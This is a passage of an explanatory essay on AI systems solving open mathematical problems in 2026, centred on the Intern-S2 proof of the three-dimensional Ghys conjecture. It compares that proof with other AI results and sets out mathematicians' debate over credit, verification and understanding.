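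"World-class" is harder to judge because nobody has defined it. According to 赵 and 雷峰网, experts in dynamical systems regard the conjecture as one of the most important long-standing open problems in their field. 凤凰网科技 and 黄 print the same sentence without the word "most". Neither version names the experts. Xie's comment supports the weaker wording. The conjecture is probably little known outside dynamics and complex geometry.

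The search for the proof apparently involved no language model except Intern-S2, but the Lean check may have used others. Neither Zhang nor 雷峰网 names the models that ran inside SHEAF, and an earlier formalisation agent from the same Peking University group depended on American models. Using other models for the check would not affect the laboratory's claim, which is about solving the problem rather than checking the solution. The Peking University group's earlier work is also the nearest rival to that claim.

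### Anderson's problem

In April 2026 the Peking University group announced that its AI system had settled a question in commutative algebra that Dan Anderson of the University of Iowa posed in 2014. The question concerns Noetherian local rings. A ring is a set with addition and multiplication, and an ideal is a subset closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. In a Noetherian ring every ideal has finitely many generators. A local ring has one ideal 𝔪 that contains all the others except the ring itself. If the ring is also Noetherian, zero is the only element that belongs to all the powers 𝔪, 𝔪², 𝔪³ and so on.

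Take a decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … and let B be the set of elements they all share. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence and every k, some ideal Aₛ in the sequence satisfies

Aₛ ⊆ B + 𝔪^k.

It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds whenever B contains only zero. Anderson asked whether the weak property implies the strong one.

A weakly quasi-complete ring need not be quasi-complete. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Rethlas, the group's proof-writing agent, found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. Every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete, so it was enough to find a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not. Rethlas drafted three plans, and two of them failed. During these attempts, its theorem search engine found a result by Jensen that constructs a ring A with unique factorisation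 whose completion (the ring obtained by adding limits) is a given ring T. Rethlas took T to be the ring of power series in x, y and z with x² = yz. Unique factorisation fails in T, because x·x and y·z are two factorisations of the same element. This difference between A and T gives A a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

A second agent, Archon, then translated the proof into about 19,000 lines of Lean in 80 hours. People downloaded paywalled papers for it but made no mathematical decisions.

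The group wrote the software, but the models came from American companies. Rethlas used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write and check proofs. Archon used three subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude Code and sent quick questions to Google's Gemini. None of these names appears in *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026), an article Peking University reprinted from the *Independent*.

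雷峰网 describes the Anderson result as the first case in China, and the first led by a university anywhere, in which AI independently solved a major conjecture. The article thus reports two Chinese firsts, half a year apart. They are compatible because Intern-S2 is a Chinese model and GPT-5.4 is not. Anderson's problem was also arguably not world-class, since it was one item on a specialist list.

### Other results from China

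The Peking University group went on to settle more problems. *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs that answer six problems from a published collection and two questions from a survey. Rethlas produced the proofs without human help, and experts then checked them. Jiedong Jiang, the first author, later helped to formalise Zhang's theorem. The better-known Manin constant conjecture says that a certain whole number attached to elliptic curves is always 1. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Rethlas proved it automatically from the statement alone, with GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model.

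The strongest earlier result by a Chinese researcher was on the Crouzeix conjecture. Yicai Global reported on 14 August that Shanmu Jin, a trainee neurosurgeon at Peking Union Medical College Hospital who had never formally studied higher mathematics, had solved it with ChatGPT 5.6.

The conjecture concerns the numerical range W(T) of a matrix T, the set of complex numbers ⟨Tv, v⟩ for all vectors v of length 1. Michel Crouzeix proposed in 2004 that, for every polynomial p,

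‖p(T)‖ ≤ 2 · max |p(z)| for z in W(T).

No constant smaller than 2 can work. For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), W(T) is a disc of radius 1/2, so with p(z) = z the left side is 1 and the maximum on the right is 1/2. The difficulty was to show that 2 is always enough. According to *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (2026), Crouzeix first proved the inequality with the constant 11.08, and he and César Palencia later lowered it to 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

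The claim about Intern-S2 is probably true, but it would therefore be false without the words "Chinese model". Chinese models had already done well on problems with known answers. For example, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. But no earlier case is known in which a Chinese model helped settle a prominent open problem, though there might well be one among less prominent problems.

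### The results from Anthropic and OpenAI

The best-known results of 2026 came from American models. On 19 July Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that a polynomial map of Cⁿ has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's map of C³ has the components

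f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. One is (0, 0, −1/4), as one can see at a glance. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2). There 1 + xy = −1/2, and hence

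f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

How Claude found the map is much less clear. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the problem since 1985, reconstructed a route to such examples by elementary means. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits David Speyer with explaining, four days after the announcement, that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao then extended the idea to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open.

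On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time. Something must push the fluid, since otherwise it would stay at rest. Yicai Global reports that the effort used 10,000 agents running for 88 hours.

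People had done much of the preparatory work. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that, hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Alpöge on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, which the company denied.

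On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. 刘 lists the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional Kakeya problem among their subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month.

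In November, Alpöge published a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2. An unreleased research version of Claude had tried to prove it in August and failed, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). But it did improve a lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis.

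### Where the Ghys proof stands

| Result in 2026 | The problem | Human part | Check | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson (April) | Posed in 2014, on a specialist list | No mathematical guidance | Lean | GPT-5.4, public; Claude and Gemini for the Lean work |
| Jacobian (July) | Open since 1939, famous | Unclear | By hand | Claude Fable 5, public |
| Crouzeix (August) | Posed in 2004, known in matrix analysis | Autonomous 16-hour run | Crouzeix, then later papers | ChatGPT 5.6, public |
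| Navier–Stokes (September) | Millennium Prize Problem | Built on an active research area | Lean | Internal OpenAI model |
| Ghys in dimension three (September) | Posed in 1995, known in complex dynamics | Two specialists, seven batches | Lean | Internal version of Intern-S2 |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | From minor to famous | Mostly one prompt per problem | Lean for some | Internal OpenAI model |
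| Riemann (November) | Millennium Prize Problem, posed in 1859 | Unclear | Lean | Claude, unreleased version in August |

The Ghys conjecture is much less famous than the Jacobian conjecture or the two prize problems. Of the problems in this section, the Crouzeix conjecture is closest to it in fame; it is nine years younger but easier to explain to mathematicians in other fields. But a problem's fame doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty. Specialists spent decades on the Jacobian conjecture, and the counterexample fits on three lines. Zhang's theorem rules out counterexamples on every compact complex threefold, so no single formula could have proved it.

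Of the proofs whose human part is public, Zhang's involved the most steering. The amount of steering depends on both the model and the software around it, so this doesn't establish that Intern-S2 is weaker than the models that worked alone. In the comparison in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove the Manin constant conjecture when used by itself, but none inside Rethlas, with a separate program checking its proofs.

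Steering also saves time. The Peking University group made two copies of a half-finished Lean project and added a human-written plan to one of them. Archon finished that copy in 2 hours and 12 minutes and the other in 3 hours and 43 minutes. It used some of the plan's intermediate results but did not follow its route.

The choice of problem matters too. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of its roughly 4,000 problems, according to Retraction Watch, or about one in eleven. A company that tries thousands of problems can publish the successes and still have an impressive list. Xu and Zhang wanted an answer to one particular question, so they could not simply move on when the model got stuck. (They had tested it on other problems as well, but have not published those results.)

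The Ghys proof was checked in Lean, which makes it one of the most securely verified results of the year. Only about 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Jin's proof was at first checked by human readers. Crouzeix went through it thoroughly and believed it was correct, and later papers cite its fourth version. Lorist and Schwenninger soon also gave a proof in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* (2026), and *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* used their main new lemma to prove a more general statement. *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three* (2026) cites two preprints that OpenAI wrote in September on a stronger form of the inequality.

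OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to formalise its own Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, whereas a team at another institution formalised Zhang's. 盛 calls the verification of Zhang's proof independent, but *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* lists Great Bay University, where Xu works, among the affiliations of Bin Dong, one of the team's two leaders. This is one more reason to have an unconnected specialist read the formal statement of the theorem, though it does not affect whether the proof is valid, since anyone can run the public code.

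The model used for the Ghys proof is less accessible than those behind the two results from the summer. Anyone with a subscription could give ChatGPT 5.6 or Claude Fable 5 the same problem and see how often it succeeds. Only the laboratory can do this with the version of Intern-S2 that Zhang used, and only OpenAI can do it with the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The Intern-S2 preview is already public, and if the laboratory also released the internal version and its harness, the Ghys proof would be the only result in the table that other groups could try to repeat entirely on their own computers.

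## Mathematicians' objections to AI work on famous problems

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using famous problems. As Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement three days earlier prompted the declaration, which discusses AI companies in general without naming any. The medallists cannot have been objecting to the proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, because Zhang posted it 18 days after the declaration and the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced it on 15 October. One signatory, Artur Avila, had worked on the conjecture with Xu.

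### What the medallists wrote

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (full text in Tao, 2026) argues mainly that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat its open problems as benchmarks for their models. Solving a famous problem was long a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea, which others then studied and simplified for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that wants to demonstrate its model needs only a correct proof, even if nobody learns anything from it.

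The medallists also object that companies often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. This raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. They also worry about the effect on mathematicians. Supervisors often choose a problem for the skills a student will develop by working on it, and a new idea survives only if mathematicians are willing to look after it and pass it on.

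刘 adds to this list that mathematicians may lack the time to verify results. The declaration doesn't mention verification, and its complaint would apply even if every AI proof were correct, because a proof can pass Lean's checks within days without anyone learning from it. The medallists think AI could speed up genuine understanding, and they don't ask anyone to stop using it. They think the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

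The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which grew out of a September 2025 workshop, warned that AI could put the foundations of science under pressure, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's result a milestone but raises questions about authorship, credit and open access to research tools. The harshest criticism is in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which cites an advisory group of mathematicians whose first recommendation was that frontier AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

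### Other views

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He worries that the declaration treats only the first attitude as right, and fears a bitter split among mathematicians.

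Gowers does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, first asking whether two successive cubes can differ by a cube. The differences between 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and this third difference is 6 however far the list of cubes continues. This pattern did not prove the theorem, but it made later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand.

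Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist at Tsinghua University, thinks mathematicians should take part in the change. Asked about the declaration in September, Yau said it was not yet clear how AI would affect mathematics (新京报, 2026). By 11 October he was comparing AI to a tsunami and urging mathematicians to surf it instead of hiding. His reason, according to *丘成桐、席南华等数学家探讨AI对数学冲击* (中国青年报, 2026), is that finding objective truth comes before everything else, and people can discuss afterwards how to digest it. The medallists fear that this discussion will never happen.

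Yau's practical argument is stronger. In *丘成桐谈AI对数学研究的影响*, Yau told the same newspaper that engineers can build a good machine, but it takes scholars to make it think. If so, mathematicians who stay away give up their influence over what the models learn. Yau also sees a risk that young scholars will become discouraged and leave. Yau believes that AI can solve problems people have already posed but has great difficulty finding new ones. Yau has a stake in this, having just launched an alliance of about a thousand mathematicians that intends to build its own mathematical model. 金 (2026), in *丘成桐谈AI与数学*, adds that one of Yau's recent papers acknowledges help from AI tools with proof ideas and calculations.

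刘 reports that Cédric Villani signed the declaration and thinks AI may bring the most fundamental change in mathematics for at least four centuries, perhaps a thousand years. These positions are compatible, since a change of that size can do great harm as well as good. Vernet (2026), in *Cédric Villani salue l’IA*, notes that Villani distinguishes fast calculation from understanding. By November Villani was warning that AI would replace mathematicians and admitting that scientists had been naive, according to Dufeigneux (2026), in *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani*.

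Haiteng Zhao, of the Shanghai laboratory, does not expect AI to replace researchers. Zhao told 刘 that AI is a tool that lets a person do more intellectual work in a given time. In Zhao's view, people still decide which questions are worth asking and where the research should go, and they can spend the time they save on better questions. Mathematicians might return to problems they had shelved because the work would have taken too long. Zhao works for the model's developer, but the Ghys proof fits Zhao's description, since Xu and Zhang chose the problem and directed the search.

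Zhang sees a problem as a kind of benchmark for how well mathematicians understand the objects it concerns, and is close to the medallists in not treating its solution as the final goal. In the interview with 刘, Zhang said that mathematics before AI went from posing a question to solving, verifying and understanding it, and then to applying the answer, with proof as the hardest part. Now that AI can help with proofs, Zhang thinks it matters more how people ask questions and how they understand and use the answers. Zhang compared this to the question "What shall we eat?", which in ancient times was about filling one's stomach but today is more likely to be about taste and nutrition.

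The mathematician Gabriel Peyré reached a similar view in November. In *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, Peyré (2026) accepts that AI now finds proofs he would have missed, but thinks it makes little sense to ask who does mathematics better. The work appeals to him because he can notice that one idea may explain two distant problems, and then build a concept that others can use.

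If understanding matters more than proving, mathematicians may need to judge each other differently. Lausson (2026), in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*, reports that Terence Tao, who signed the declaration only months after appearing in an OpenAI promotional video, called for "maths 2.0" at Harvard in mid-November. Mathematicians would have to show what they know at the blackboard, and would no longer be ranked by the number of problems they had solved.

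### The Ghys conjecture as a benchmark

The medallists' objection to benchmarks applies to the Shanghai laboratory, which took up research problems partly to force its model to improve. Press accounts of its announcement call the conjecture a touchstone ("a benchmark" in Yicai Global's translation) for mathematical reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that the laboratory also plans to feed any breakthroughs it makes with the same tools in other disciplines back into its platform. This plan makes the theorem a stage in developing a product. The announcement also presented the proof as a national first, which is a matter of prestige and has no bearing on complex dynamics.

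Xu and Zhang wanted the answer for mathematical reasons, not because the problem was famous. In *On holomorphic partially hyperbolic systems*, they conjectured that every holomorphic map with a contracting, a central and an expanding direction on a complex threefold belongs, up to a finite cover, to one of three known families. They warned that this might be hard to prove because the corresponding question for Anosov maps, Ghys's conjecture, was still open. Zhang's theorem has now settled that question, which removes one obstacle to the larger classification.

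The laboratory's motives and the mathematicians' could have conflicted. The laboratory's interest in publicity would have damaged the mathematics if it had led the laboratory to announce the result before there was a paper, or to move on to an easier problem when the model got stuck. But Zhang posted the paper 16 days before the announcement. The national claim may have misled readers about who did what, but it doesn't seem to have harmed the theorem.

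The medallists' fear of mass production doesn't apply to one theorem that two specialists spent weeks working out with the model. It would be more relevant if the laboratory carried out its plan on a large scale and could not find an expert like Zhang for every problem.

Two more specific criticisms do apply. According to 金, Tao wants developers to report their failures and computing costs along with their successes. The laboratory has published neither its results on the other problems it tested in July nor the amount of computing it used for this one. Zhang also used an internal model, a practice the advisory group advised companies against. A strict reading of that advice might exempt the laboratory because it is a research institute, but other mathematicians are at the same disadvantage either way, which is the access problem the European Mathematical Society raised.

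### The write-up and credit for earlier work

The complaint about hasty write-ups does not apply to Zhang's paper. It first explains the strategy and identifies the new method in each step, then shows where each step fails in higher codimension. Zhang also discussed the problem with other mathematicians, including Aaron Brown and Keiji Oguiso, a coauthor of the paper on nonstandard tori described earlier. The medallists value such discussions and fear that AI will crowd them out.

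Zhang also credits earlier work carefully. Zhang says that Ghys had "essentially established" the special coordinates on stable leaves, and cites the page of Ghys's paper that contains the rest of the topological argument. These credits make it clear that the first theorem removes one assumption from a 1995 result.

The paper's 14 references include no earlier work on invariant connections in dynamics, which may be a gap, since Masahiko Kanai used such a connection to study geodesic flows in the 1980s. Many authors would consider the tool too standard to need a citation, but the part of the proof that uses it is also the part that most resembles the ideas from differential geometry that Zhang said the model had supplied. If the model took the argument from a particular paper, that paper's author deserves credit, and Zhang may have had no way of knowing. The medallists' question about attribution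 therefore can't be settled while the dialogues remain private.

Chinese mathematicians at the event on 11 October set out standards for checking and responsibility, which the declaration hardly covers. He Xuhua, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, told 韩 (2026) of *China Science Daily* that AI may speed up exploration but must not lower the standard of proof, and that results must survive rigorous, independent checks. Xi Nanhua, president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, said that authors stake their reputations even on a preprint, whereas AI companies want to show what their models can do and can publish papers full of errors. Xi also accused the companies of picking other people's peaches, a Chinese expression for taking the fruits of others' work.

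The Ghys proof meets He's standard, since Zhang disclosed the use of AI and a separate team checked the proof in Lean. It also meets Xi's, because Zhang takes responsibility for the paper by name. The charge of peach-picking does not apply, since the laboratory worked with two people who had studied the problem for years, one of whom is the paper's sole author.

### Understanding and the training of students

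Readers can learn from Zhang's paper why the theorem is true, which is the kind of insight the medallists say a solution should provide. The volume estimate behind two of the paper's three theorems is short enough for a graduate student to explain at a blackboard. The medallists' objection is much more justified for the model's unpublished derivations, because other mathematicians can't learn from them unless the laboratory releases them.

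The effect on students is harder to assess. Years of work on the Ghys conjecture led Zhang to two earlier papers and developed the judgement needed to tell useful ideas from dead ends in a 400-page report. The medallists want problems to have this effect. Haiteng Zhao's picture, in which people steer and AI accelerates, requires people with that judgement. A student who gave every hard problem to a model from the start might never acquire it. Zhang learned the subject before such models existed, so this case cannot show whether the next generation will be able to steer them.

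The mathematician Tian Ye told 中国青年报 that final examinations and doctoral theses would soon need to put more weight on whether students really understand mathematics. Students in complex dynamics can no longer take the three-dimensional case as a thesis problem, but they can still work on the 2 + 2 case in dimension four, and Zhang's paper explains why the known methods fail there.

It is also too early to know whether the ideas in the proof will become part of the subject, which the medallists consider the real test of a solution. Other mathematicians would have to simplify the argument, teach it and use it on new problems, which usually takes years. In early December 2026, the paper was just over two months old.
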